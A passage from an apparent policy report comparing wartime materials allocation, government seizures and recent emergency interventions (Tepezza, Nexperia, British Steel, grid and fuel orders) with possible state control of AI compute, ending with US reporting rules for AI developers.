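Under ratings, the aircraft factory receives no steel even though it has top priority. If officials create a higher rating for it, it receives its 40 units, the shipyard receives 60 and the tank factory receives nothing. The tank factory then has a strong reason to ask for the new rating too. Once all three have it, the new rating no longer gives any of them priority over the others.

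Under allotments, a central board starts with the 100 units of steel and decides who gets them. It might find that the shipyard cannot use 20 of the units it ordered until next quarter. (In 1942 officials found that some shipyards held steel that workers would not be able to install for another 18 months.) The board also reduces the tank and aircraft programmes, and keeps 10 units for farm machinery. Nobody receives everything they ordered, but each factory knows in advance how much steel it will have and can plan its work accordingly.

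Steel allotments work only if the board hands out roughly as much as the mills can produce and can make users reduce their plans, because allotments do not increase the supply of steel.

### The Production Requirements Plan

The War Production Board first tried to allocate materials by dealing with every factory directly. Under its Production Requirements Plan, each manufacturer reported its orders and their priority ratings, its stocks, and the materials it expected to need. Officials in Washington added up the requests, compared them with supply, and told each plant how much it could buy over the next three months. If they had to cut a plant's copper, they could also cut the steel it could no longer use.

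The plan began as a voluntary scheme in late 1941, and the board made it compulsory in 1942. The Bureau of the Budget's history is inconsistent about the plan's coverage. *Defensive War* puts it at about 30,000 plants from the third quarter, while *Full Tide of War*, a later part of the history, puts it at about 10,000 larger contractors from October.

Critics of the plan objected that a company making valves or bearings seldom knew which weapon they would end up in, so it could not say how urgent its needs were. If a manufacturer failed to file its report, or officials lost it, the plant could close, even one making an essential part for a bombsight. The Army had a further reason to object, since a successful plan would have replaced the ratings that the military issued for itself.

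The reports revealed large surplus stocks, which helped production in some places. But according to an earlier history cited by Landon-Lane and Rockoff, the board had too few staff to handle the paperwork, had too little time to prepare, and faced opposition from within.

### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had run the military's munitions board, designed the replacement. The War Production Board announced his Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942. The plan took partial effect on 1 April 1943 and full effect on 1 July, and lasted until the end of the war.

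The plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Nearly every military programme needed at least one of these metals, so a limit on metal would also limit the demand for factories, parts and labour. The cycle ran every quarter:

1. Subcontractors calculated how much metal they needed for each unit of their product and told the main contractors. The contractors added their own needs and reported to the agency that had placed the order.
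2. Each of these "claimant agencies", such as the War Department, submitted its total claim to the War Production Board. There were seven claimants at first. By August 1943 there were fourteen, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), including one for civilian supply.
3. The board's Requirements Committee compared the claims with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed allotment.
4. Each agency adjusted its programme to fit and divided its allotment among its main contractors.
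5. The contractors kept what they needed and passed the rest down to their subcontractors. Each share carried an allotment number that worked like a ration ticket.
6. The mills filled orders that carried an allotment number, then reported their shipments to the board.

Some manufacturers sold common goods to so many customers that nobody could trace the metal in the goods to a particular programme. In December 1942 the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* listed such goods as Class B products, and their makers applied directly to the board for metal.

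Cheating carried the same maximum penalty as breaking a DPA order does today. Priority ratings still applied to other goods but no longer affected deliveries of the three metals. Gropman explains in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* that once the committee had divided the supply, it treated all approved programmes as equally valid.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff reproduce the board's figures for the last quarter of 1943:

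| Metal | Requested by agencies | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors | Estimated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 15.4 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 450 | 364 | 331 | 345 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 803 | 728 | 686 | 782 |

The agencies asked for 27% more carbon steel than the mills were likely to produce, and the committee cut their claims by about 15%. It still allotted about 9% more than the estimated supply, perhaps to keep pressure on the mills. The agencies then passed on less metal than they had received. The main contractors' allotments of copper and aluminium came to less than the supply.

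### How much difference the plan made

In statistical tests using monthly figures, Landon-Lane and Rockoff found no general acceleration in munitions output after the Controlled Materials Plan began. Output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Historians had long described the plan as one of the main reasons for the success of American war production. Annual figures seem to support that view, because munitions output rose by nearly 80% between 1942 and 1943.

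They also argue that metal was no longer very scarce by then. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October. Agencies would not have left allotments unused if the metal had still been hard to find. In their view, high profits and government money for new factories explain the growth in output better than central planning does.

The monthly figures are good evidence that the plan did not cause most of the growth. They are weaker evidence about whether it divided the metal sensibly, since total output does not show whether the right weapons arrived in the right order. Part of the improvement also came from reducing the programmes. The Army's supply programme for 1942 stood at $62 billion in February of that year, more than any system of ratings or allotments could have delivered. After several revisions it was down to $31 billion in November, roughly what industry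 produced.

Overstated claims remained a problem under the plan. The office that allotted aluminium to aircraft makers apparently kept what one history calls a "double set of books" for the first two quarters. It claimed more metal than it needed and did not reduce its production plans when the board gave it less.

Parts were also a problem, because a shipyard could have all its steel and still lack valves, motors or turbines, which contractors continued to buy under the old ratings. The Navy might receive electrical equipment for ships that would not be launched for another year while the Army waited for the same equipment for an urgent programme. From February 1943 the War Production Board approved delivery schedules for the scarcest parts, and for some of them decided which factory could take an order.

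### What happened to civilian production

**The Second World War**

The War Production Board reduced civilian production mainly by prohibition. It issued about 350 limitation orders, which restricted or banned the manufacture or use of particular goods except on military contracts. About 400 other orders banned the use of scarce materials in particular products, such as chrome in car trim. The board issued most orders of each kind in 1942.

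The last civilian car left the production line on 10 February 1942. The car industry had employed more than 500,000 people and used 80% of the country's rubber. During the war its factories made more than half of all American aircraft engines and about 80% of tanks and tank parts. Two orders, in February and May 1942, stopped production of more than 400 other civilian products that used iron and steel.

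The board sometimes spread the loss unevenly. In the stove industry, it moved 92 larger plants to war work and left all normal production to about 250 plants owned by companies with annual sales of $2 million or less. This kept some stoves on sale and protected smaller companies. In other industries, small companies often did worse than large ones. About 100 large companies won most of the military contracts, and many small ones went bankrupt because they could not obtain materials.

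War production rose from 2% of total output in 1939 to 40% in 1943, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. The same account finds that total consumption, adjusted for inflation, still rose every year from 1942, because the economy had started with many unemployed workers and idle factories. Some economists doubt that wartime prices are a reliable basis for such figures. Even if total consumption did rise, some goods, such as cars, were hard to buy.

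Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, limited how much paper each newspaper could have, but he refused to stop papers from printing comic strips, as the Army wanted. He thought a government that could ban comic strips would go on to ban cartoons and other material it considered wasteful. A compute quota could raise the same concern if officials moved from limiting a company's accelerators to deciding which commercial uses deserved them.

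The controls also outlasted the worst shortages. War production peaked in November 1943, and Nelson wanted to let some factories return to civilian work. The Army opposed this, as did some companies that still had war contracts and did not want competitors to reach the civilian market first. Gropman writes that the Army forced Nelson out in the summer of 1944.

**The Korean War**

Congress passed the DPA in 1950 to speed up mobilisation for the Korean War, as Bell recounts in *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*. This time the government reduced civilian production by percentages instead of stopping whole industries:

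- It cut non-defence use of copper by 15% in January and February 1951 and by 20% in March, and also cut civilian use of zinc and nickel, according to Time.
- From 1 April, makers of cars, televisions, stoves and similar goods had to manage with 20% less steel than in the first half of 1950. The cut was to reach 30% after 1 July, as Time reported.
- A new Controlled Materials Plan began on 1 July 1951. The original version covered only defence production and left civilian companies to compete for the remaining metal, according to Time.

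In April 1951, President Truman said he expected controls over materials to become "tighter and tighter" for at least a year (Truman Library, 1951). The government gave car makers production quotas. MotorCities, a car industry heritage organisation, reports that their output fell by 1.3 million vehicles in 1951 and by another million in 1952. That is a total fall of roughly a third from about 6.7 million cars in 1950. Part of the fall came from a 53-day steel strike that followed the *Youngstown* ruling in 1952.

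The government lifted these controls much faster. President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, suspended wage controls on 6 February in *Executive Order 10434*, on the grounds that supply and demand were approaching balance. He kept controls on strategic materials at first, according to Time's *The New Freedom*, but the car quotas ended in March, four months before the armistice. Car output rose to more than six million that year. Congress still expected "some diversion" of materials and facilities when it passed the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1953* at the end of June.

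Car makers recovered quickly partly because they had never stopped making cars. A cloud company that lost 30% of its machines to a government order would similarly keep its staff, software and most of its customers. If it had to stop all commercial work, it might have few customers left when the order ended.

### Who ran the seized businesses

The government did not necessarily change a business's work when it took possession. In most Second World War cases, it was trying to end a labour dispute and wanted the business to keep making the same goods with the same machines.

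**The railways, 1917–20**

In an earlier case of rating inflation, government departments had marked so much freight as urgent by late 1917 that trains blocked the eastern ports and rail yards. President Wilson took possession of most of the country's railways on 28 December and put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge.

McAdoo ran the railways as a single system. In 1918 he transferred authority from the company presidents to federal managers, most of whom were experienced railway officers. They shared locomotives and wagons between companies, opened terminals to competitors' trains, and cancelled duplicate passenger services. The government also raised wages and freight charges.

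The railway companies kept ownership of their railways and received rent based on their average operating income over three earlier years. Congress returned the railways on 1 March 1920, nearly 16 months after the fighting ended. Federal operation had lasted 26 months, and the government lost more than $1 billion on the arrangement.

**The coal mines, 1943**

President Roosevelt seized the coal mines on 1 May 1943, during a national miners' strike over pay. The Interior Secretary, Harold Ickes, took formal responsibility for thousands of mines. The managers kept running the mines as agents of the government, and they raised the American flag and put up signs declaring the mines US property.

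Under government control, miners dug the same coal with the same equipment, mostly for the same customers. The main changes were in pay and working conditions. Further strikes interrupted production. The government returned the mines by mid-October, but seized them again on 1 November after another strike. It then agreed terms with the union and gave the mines back during 1944.

**Montgomery Ward, 1944–45**

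The retailer Montgomery Ward had 600 stores, 78,000 employees and about two-fifths of the country's mail-order business, according to Lawfare. It had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings by presenting itself as essential to the war effort. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to follow the National War Labor Board's orders on union rights.

Roosevelt sent officials to take over the company's Chicago operations in April 1944, and soldiers carried Avery out of his office. The Commerce Department held the site for about two weeks, until employees voted on union representation. The dispute continued, and in December the Army seized company sites in seven cities and applied the labour board's orders, although Avery and his senior executives refused to cooperate. Customers could still order the usual goods.

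The company argued that a shop did not produce anything, so the wartime seizure law did not cover it. A district judge agreed in January 1945, but an appeals court reversed his decision in June. The government returned the sites in October, before the Supreme Court had ruled. A datacentre owner could similarly argue that computing does not count as production.

**How many seizures there were**

The number of US seizures during the Second World War depends on whether one counts orders or sites. The government issued several dozen seizure orders, each of which could cover anything from one factory to thousands of mines. The orders also gave managers a good deal of freedom. In one, Roosevelt told the Secretary of War to let the existing management continue its work "to the maximum degree possible", where this was consistent with the order's aims.

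The tests used earlier for friction and control give different results for these three cases:

| Business | Who chose the work | Could the owner refuse? | Could the state check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | Federal managers | No | Yes, they ran the trains | Control |
| Coal mines | Existing managers, within government instructions | Not legally | Yes, through required reports | Mostly friction |
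| Montgomery Ward | Existing managers for sales; the Army for labour terms | Not legally, but executives resisted | Partly | Control of labour terms, friction elsewhere |

The government had legal authority to control far more at the mines and Montgomery Ward than it did, and it used that authority to settle a dispute. A government that seized a datacentre to end a strike or prevent a bankruptcy might also leave the customers' work alone. If it wanted the machines for its own use, the railways would be the closer comparison.

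### State ownership with private operation

In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the government, by contrast, paid for and owned the new plants but hired companies and universities to run them. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State in return for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory.

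The contractors hired the staff and ran the equipment day to day. The Army decided what the plants had to produce, approved the spending and took all the output. By the tests used here, the Army controlled the plants, even though few of the machine operators worked for the government.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the arrangement permanent. From January 1947 a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned the plants and the nuclear material they produced, while contractors continued to operate the plants. The government could also replace an operator without changing the ownership, as it had when General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont in September 1946.

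This pattern affected existing customers less directly than a seizure, because the plants were new and had no customers to displace. But the project competed with other users for materials. In September 1942 its director obtained permission to use the highest priority rating, AAA. Copper was so scarce that engineers made electrical conductors for Oak Ridge from about 14,700 tons of silver borrowed from the Treasury.

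The effect on future customers was greater. The 1946 Act barred private companies from owning nuclear reactors, except small research facilities, until Congress changed the law in 1954, and they could not own nuclear fuel until 1964. An AI equivalent could be a state-owned datacentre that a cloud company runs for the government. Existing customers might notice little more than stronger competition for chips, power and engineers, unless Congress also restricted private ownership as it did in 1946.

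### How far the comparison with compute holds

Compute resembles the three wartime metals in that a few companies own most of it and it can be measured. Officials could compare very different projects by the accelerator-hours they need, much as they once compared tanks and ships by the steel they needed.

The chain of allotments would also resemble the wartime one. A ministry could receive a fixed number of accelerator-hours and divide them among its contractors, who would give the cloud provider an allotment number. The provider would report the hours used, as the steel mills reported their shipments. The wartime record suggests that officials would need to check the ministries' claims as carefully as the provider's reports.

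**Machines can change jobs quickly**

The comparison with compute is weaker once the resource is in use. Steel built into a ship's hull could not be used for a tank, and a car factory needed months to convert to war work. Software can move an accelerator from a chatbot to a government job within minutes, if the job is ready to run on that type of chip, and move it back just as quickly. A compute board could therefore change its allotments every day instead of every quarter, and would have less reason to stop commercial work long before the state needed the machines.

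**Unused compute cannot be saved**

If a wartime agency overstated its needs, it could store the extra steel for later, but unused accelerator time cannot be recovered. A compute quota would therefore need a rule that returns unused machines to commercial customers, particularly if ministries inflated their claims as the wartime agencies did.

**Chips date quickly**

The War Production Board took eight months to bring the Controlled Materials Plan from announcement into full operation, and the federal government ran the railways for 26 months. If the world's stock of AI compute kept tripling every year, it would double in eight months and grow almost elevenfold in 26. A site with 5% of the world's AI compute at the start of a 26-month seizure would have less than 0.5% when the owner got it back, unless the government had kept adding new chips.

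Rapid growth would also weaken a quota that reserved a fixed number of machines. If the government reserved 30,000 of a provider's 100,000 accelerators, it would hold 30% of them. If the provider then grew to 300,000 similar accelerators, the same reservation would cover only 10%. A quota set as a percentage would reserve more machines as the provider grew, leaving more machines unavailable to its customers.

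## Evidence from recent interventions in vaccines, chips, steel and power

Since 2020, governments have used emergency powers on a vaccine contractor, a chipmaker, a steelworks and the electricity supply of datacentres. In October 2026 the US government turned to the Defense Production Act to pay for more refining of petrol and diesel. As far as the public record shows, none of these measures displaced an AI company's customers, but they do show how state intervention in a plant affected other businesses that depended on it.

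### Covid-19 vaccines and the Tepezza shortage

Horizon Therapeutics sold Tepezza, the only drug approved in the US for thyroid eye disease, a rare condition that can threaten sight. Horizon relied on a contract manufacturer, Catalent, to prepare the finished drug, and had a contract for capacity at Catalent's plant in Bloomington, Indiana.

In late 2020 Operation Warp Speed, the US government's Covid-19 vaccine programme, used the DPA to order the manufacturer Catalent to prioritise certain vaccines. Catalent cancelled production slots for Horizon Therapeutics' drug Tepezza that December, according to Fierce Pharma's *Horizon faces Tepezza disruptions as manufacturer Catalent tapped for Warp Speed*. Horizon Therapeutics (2020) told investors that these slots had been guaranteed.

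About 2,000 people were taking the drug in the third quarter of 2020. They may have gone without it for more than four months, according to *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

Horizon lost roughly a quarter's sales. Scrip's *With Return Of Tepezza Supply, Horizon Is Ready To Get Back* gives a later full-year forecast of more than $1.55 billion despite the missing quarter, or about $517 million for each of the other three. The loss was probably smaller than that quarterly average, because demand for the drug was growing and some patients only postponed their treatment. Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply* reported that Horizon's shares fell by as much as 10% on the day of the announcement, when the company was worth about $15 billion.

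The shortage ended after the US drugs regulator approved a manufacturing change that produced more vials in each slot. The new supply began in April 2021, according to Eyewire's *Horizon Therapeutics to resupply market with Tepezza*. An AI developer that lost some of its accelerators could similarly try to serve more requests with each remaining one.

The government's order to Catalent caused losses for Horizon, whose contract did not protect its manufacturing slots. Horizon probably could not have recovered those losses from Catalent, because the Defense Production Act protects companies that comply with such orders from damages claims.

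An AI developer that lost rented accelerators to a rated order might restore its service faster than a drug company could resume production, because it can move its software to another cloud provider without a regulator's approval. A drug company needs that approval to change how or where it makes a medicine. The developer loses this advantage if other providers have no suitable machines free.

*Invoking Defense Production Act for COVID-19 vaccines causing shortages of some drugs*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes shortages of other medicines as drugmakers moved resources to vaccines, but the link between a government order and a commercial customer's loss is clearest for Tepezza.

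### Nexperia and the limits of power at headquarters

Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes chips for cars and other products. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it in 2018. Nexperia's chips, like AI accelerators, cross borders before they are finished.

The Dutch minister's order under the Goods Availability Act, issued in late September 2025, gave him a veto over the company's decisions. In October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles disputes within companies, suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had also founded Wingtech. It also placed the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under independent administration.

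China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Honda had to stop making some cars and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the block after President Trump met President Xi in late October. In November the Dutch government suspended its order, calling the suspension a "show of goodwill".

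Supply did not return to normal, because the court's measures stayed in force and Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese unit no longer worked together. Headquarters sent wafers to the Chinese factory, which turned them into finished chips, and the Chinese unit complained that headquarters had interrupted those shipments. Headquarters accused the Chinese subsidiaries of refusing to pay for wafers they had received and of opening bank accounts without permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

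**Why the order did not reach the factory**

Dutch law could settle who managed the parent company and how its shares were voted, but the Dutch authorities had no power over managers, banks or courts in China. A parent company normally controls its subsidiaries by appointing their directors, who follow its instructions. That control depends on local managers obeying, banks accepting the parent's signatures, and local courts enforcing its rights.

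Headquarters could still withhold wafers. This put pressure on the Chinese unit but also reduced the supply of finished chips to Nexperia's own customers. The Chinese government had similar power because it could stop finished chips from leaving the country. Each government could interrupt production but could not make the whole supply chain run.

A government that took over a chip designer would face a similar problem. The designer's managers could not make a foreign fab or packaging plant deliver, even if they obeyed every instruction. For most AI chips, the government would be in a weaker position than in the Nexperia case, because other companies own the foreign plants.

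**The position in late 2026**

The dispute has continued for more than a year:

- In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia and kept its earlier measures in force. Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026) lists an interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, and a court-appointed director among those running the company.
- In August a court in Dongguan, China, froze the Dutch company's shares in its Chinese subsidiaries until August 2029. Nexperia says it has no control over those businesses. They have been testing wafers from Chinese suppliers, which would let them manage without the Dutch side.
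- In November Nexperia claimed $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China, as reported by Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. Wingtech rejects the claim, and has a claim of its own for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) before a Chinese court.
- On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper.

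The court-appointed officials now plan to find out whether investors would buy a majority or minority stake. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny intending to divide the company, while Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations. The minister suspended his order after less than two months, but this did not end the conflict it had helped to start.

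### British Steel: direction first, ownership later

British Steel's Scunthorpe site has the last two blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, said British Steel was losing £700,000 a day and that it was considering closing the furnaces. Raw materials were running low, so the furnaces might have gone out before the government and Jingye reached an agreement.

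In April 2025 Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which let ministers order British Steel to keep its furnaces running while Jingye remained the owner. The business department sent a team to the site, secured raw materials and began paying many of the company's bills.

Customers gained from this intervention. The National Audit Office's *Government spends £377 million in 9 months* (2026) names Network Rail, which looks after most of Britain's railway tracks, as a customer that a closure would have affected. Taxpayers bore the cost:

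| Period or date | Cost to the government |
|---|---|
| 12 April 2025 to 31 January 2026 | £377 million, including £15 million for advisers |
| By 18 June 2026 | £555 million for working capital, such as wages and raw materials |
| By 30 June 2026 (forecast made in March) | £642 million, including advisers |
| During 2028, at the same rate of spending | More than £1.5 billion |

The figures for June come from the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026), and the others from the National Audit Office. The government classed the early spending as a loan, but the auditors found no repayment schedule and doubted that British Steel could repay it.

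The government took British Steel into public ownership on 16 July 2026 (BusinessGreen, *Government officially brings British Steel into public ownership*, 2026), after directing the plant for 15 months without owning it. In September the Public Accounts Committee found that the company was still costing £1.3 million a day, and that the department could not say how long this would last or what the final bill would be.

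State support for the plant did not give other companies a right to its steel. The department told the committee that it could not help businesses that struggled to get steel from British manufacturers.

A state could use the same method to rescue a failing datacentre company. It would order the site to stay open and pay the electricity bill itself, so customers would keep their service. How long it paid would depend on why the company had failed. British Steel lost money on its ordinary operations, so the government had no obvious point at which to stop paying. If a datacentre company had too much debt but plenty of paying customers, the government could probably find a buyer sooner.

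### Emergency orders on electricity

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, a 1935 US law, gives the Energy Secretary broad power over the electricity system in an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generation. The Energy Department used it in response to 39 events between 2000 and 1 October 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). More than half of those events were storms, heatwaves or other extreme weather.

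Until 2025 the orders mostly required power plants to run or connected one region's grid to another. In January 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would also issue orders covering backup generators, which datacentres and other large electricity users keep for power cuts. Seven grid operators obtained such orders that winter, and the Energy Department issued seven more over the summer.

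**How an order reaches a datacentre**

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) shows how the power works:

1. PJM first uses the ordinary power plants and other tools available to it.
2. If it is about to cut off ordinary customers, or is already doing so, it can direct large users' backup generators to start. PJM (2026) planned for them to be running within 15 minutes.
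3. The datacentre takes power from its own generators, which leaves more grid electricity for everyone else.
4. PJM gives the department a list of the generators it called on, within a day of the date it did so.

The order exempts generators that serve critical needs, including those at hospitals, defence sites, emergency call centres and water treatment plants. It has no general exemption for AI or cloud companies.

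If the generators work, every accelerator can keep running and customers may notice nothing. The owner has to provide fuel and accept wear on the equipment, although the order allows costs to be recovered through electricity rates. Ari Peskoe, an energy law specialist at Harvard, told Spotlight PA (2026) that the orders were "probably a win-win" because starting the generators costs less than a blackout would.

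**Whether grid operators have used the orders**

No public source confirms that a US grid operator made a datacentre switch to its generators under these orders in 2025 or 2026. On 2 July 2026, conditions "nearly compelled" PJM to use the authority, and it told datacentres and other large users to be ready to switch within 15 minutes. By late July, neither PJM nor SPP, a grid operator for much of the central United States, had used the authority.

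PJM received another order for 13–16 October. It also issued an alert for that week, which required no action from customers, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026).

In October the Congressional Research Service still considered it unclear how much backup generators had run in these emergencies. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generation ran in Florida in February under three federal orders, but this does not show that any datacentre had to take part.

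**Disconnection in Texas**

Texas has a stronger measure, a 2025 law that commentators call a "kill switch", which lets utilities disconnect large, non-critical users such as datacentres during a grid emergency. James Roth of Bloom Energy told pv magazine's *Energy storage reshapes data center siting amid US regulatory pressure* (2025) that operators who have promised customers constant service cannot bear this risk. His company sells on-site power systems, so it benefits if datacentre owners agree with him. There appears to be no public record of a utility using the law to disconnect a datacentre.

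A datacentre with enough backup power could keep running through a disconnection. Without it, training and customer services would stop together, because a power cut cannot be limited to one of them.

**Limits on a longer electricity quota**

Two rulings in autumn 2026 would make it harder to turn these short orders into a lasting limit on datacentres. In September a federal appeals court cancelled an order that had delayed the closure of a Michigan coal plant. It held that planned closures are normally a matter for the states, and that section 202(c) covers risks that need an immediate response from the Energy Department. A two-day order in a heatwave fits that description much better than a year-long quota.

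In October the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power, rejected a plan from the grid operator PJM under which new datacentres could join the grid without providing matching generation if they accepted cuts to their power before an emergency. The commission thought the plan would intrude on the states' powers and appeared to discriminate against large users. It approved a registry of users that need 50 megawatts or more, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. The registry will record each site's location and expected growth in demand, so PJM will know better which datacentres it could call on to cut their use.

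### Fuel: redirecting supply and creating it

On 22 October 2026 President Trump determined that oil production and refining were essential to national defence, and invoked a part of the DPA that allows financial incentives. The government did not order any refinery to serve one customer before another. In his memo, Trump attributed the lack of capacity to constrained financing, long lead times, permits and supply chain problems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

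The Energy Department planned to spend $150 million and said this would raise output by millions of gallons a day. Petrol then cost an average of $4.29 a gallon, 40% more than a year earlier, and diesel cost $6.32, 74% more. The experts who spoke to CBS News for *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* expected little effect on prices. Tom Kloza, an adviser to Gulf Oil, said there was "no slack in U.S. refining" and that refineries take months to bring units back into service.

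The figures support their doubts. American refineries were making about 14.8 million barrels a day of petrol, diesel and similar fuels, or roughly 620 million gallons. Each extra million gallons would add about 0.16% to a day's output. Prices also depend on the world market, and the United States already produced more of these fuels than it used. It is too early to measure the programme's effect on fuel buyers.

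Funding for refineries is meant to create new supply, whereas the order to Catalent redirected existing supply. Redirection can work within days or weeks, but it deprives other buyers. The US government could have redirected fuel by restricting exports, which included about 1.4 million barrels of diesel a day. American drivers might have paid less, but foreign buyers would have lost that diesel.

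Backup generators are also different, because they are usually idle. Running them gives the grid more electricity without taking any from other users. A full datacentre has no unused accelerators to add in this way.

**Example: 50,000 accelerators for a cyberattack**

If a ministry needs 50,000 accelerators for 90 days to respond to a cyberattack, and every suitable machine in the country is in use, it may be able to get them within weeks by placing a rated order. Commercial customers would then have 50,000 fewer for those 90 days.

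If the ministry instead subsidises a new datacentre, no existing customer loses access to a machine. But the datacentre takes 18 months to open, so the capacity arrives long after the ministry needed it.

Even the subsidy may redirect more accelerators than it adds. If the chipmakers have already sold all their output, the new datacentre can get its 50,000 accelerators only by displacing other buyers' orders. The total supply grows only if someone also expands the production of chips, memory and packaging.

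### The cases under the four tests

The table applies the tests of control used earlier. It treats the power orders and the Texas law as one case, although only the Texas law allows disconnection.

| Case | Who chose the work? | Could the owner refuse or substitute? | Could the state check? | How long did it last? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalent (Tepezza) | The government, for the vaccine slots | Not because of other customers' bookings | Probably, because it was waiting for the vaccines | About four months for Tepezza patients | Control of the slots, friction for other work |
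| Nexperia | Managers, subject to the minister's veto | Not legally in the Netherlands; the Chinese units disobeyed | At headquarters, but not in China | Under two months for the order, over a year for the court's measures | Friction |
| British Steel | Ministers decided that the furnaces would run | No | Yes, through a team on site | 15 months, then public ownership | Control over whether the furnaces ran |
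| Electricity | Datacentre owners | Only if exempt or without usable backup | Yes, through electricity data and PJM's reports | Usually a few days per order | Friction |
| Fuel | Refinery owners | Yes, they could decline the money | Only how they spent it | Began in October 2026 | Neither |

The two cases of control had opposite effects on customers. Horizon lost its slots at Catalent because the government wanted capacity that others had booked, while Scunthorpe's customers kept their supplier because the government wanted the plant to continue its existing work.

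The Nexperia dispute caused wider disruption than either of them, even though it produced only friction. Honda stopped making some cars although no Dutch or Chinese official chose which chips it should lose. A business that prepares only for a deliberate reallocation of its compute could therefore miss a larger risk, that two governments fight over its supplier and nobody can run the supplier properly.

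### How representative the cases are

These cases are not a random sample. The Tepezza shortage became public because Horizon had to warn its investors and its patients had no other approved drug. US agencies place rated orders regularly, and most attract no attention, probably because suppliers can fit them in without cancelling other customers' work. Judging by Tepezza alone would therefore overstate the harm from a typical rated order.

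There may also be an error in the other direction, because a company could lose its place in the queue to the state without knowing it. Suppliers do not always tell customers why a delivery is late, and some defence orders are secret.

Governments also choose where to intervene. Less than a year before the Scunthorpe order, Tata Steel closed the last blast furnace at Port Talbot in Wales, where it was losing about £1 million a day. The British government did not order that plant to stay open. It committed £500 million towards electric furnaces, and 2,800 people lost their jobs, according to Nation.Cymru's *£377m spent saving blast furnaces months after Port Talbot closure* (2026). Scunthorpe alone would make state direction seem like the normal response to a failing steelworks.

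Scunthorpe's customers also had more to gain from intervention than most, because the steelworks would otherwise have closed. A profitable datacentre with a full order book would stay open without intervention, and any machine the state took would come from a paying user.

Some of the evidence comes from parties with money at stake. Horizon's own announcements are the main source for its cancelled slots, and Nexperia and Wingtech are suing each other over the events they describe. The electricity orders show what the US government was prepared to authorise, but PJM never gave the instruction, so nobody knows how many AI datacentres could start their generators in 15 minutes and run on them for several days.

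## What the US government has tried with AI companies since 2023

Since 2023 the US government has required AI companies to report on their models and hardware, planned for priority access to computers in an emergency, and threatened Anthropic with an order under the Defense Production Act. It then told its agencies and contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Most of these steps concerned information or terms of use, and only the plan for priority access concerned computing capacity.

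### The 2023 reporting order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to collect information from AI companies. Under section 4.2, developers of the most powerful models had to report on their training activities, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. As Rozenshtein explains, the legal basis was Title VII of the Act, which lets the government gather information from industry. The order did not use Title I, which covers priority orders and allocations.

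Companies also had to report where their largest computing clusters were and how powerful they were. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to:

- models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences
- clusters in a single datacentre that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second.

An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, so a reportable cluster had around 100,000 of them. At full theoretical speed, the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. Real training runs might reach 40% of that speed and take about a month.

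The reporting duty was a mild burden, and the companies' customers probably didn't notice it. The information would have mattered more in an emergency, because officials need to know who has the country's compute before they can reserve a share of it.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Republicans had called the reporting duty overreach, but Rozenshtein points out that the Trump administration later threatened to use a far more coercive part of the DPA. He thinks Biden's order helps both sides in a dispute over such a threat. The order makes it harder for a company to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all, but a reporting duty under Title VII does not show that every demand under Title I is lawful.

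### Priority access in the 2025 Action Plan

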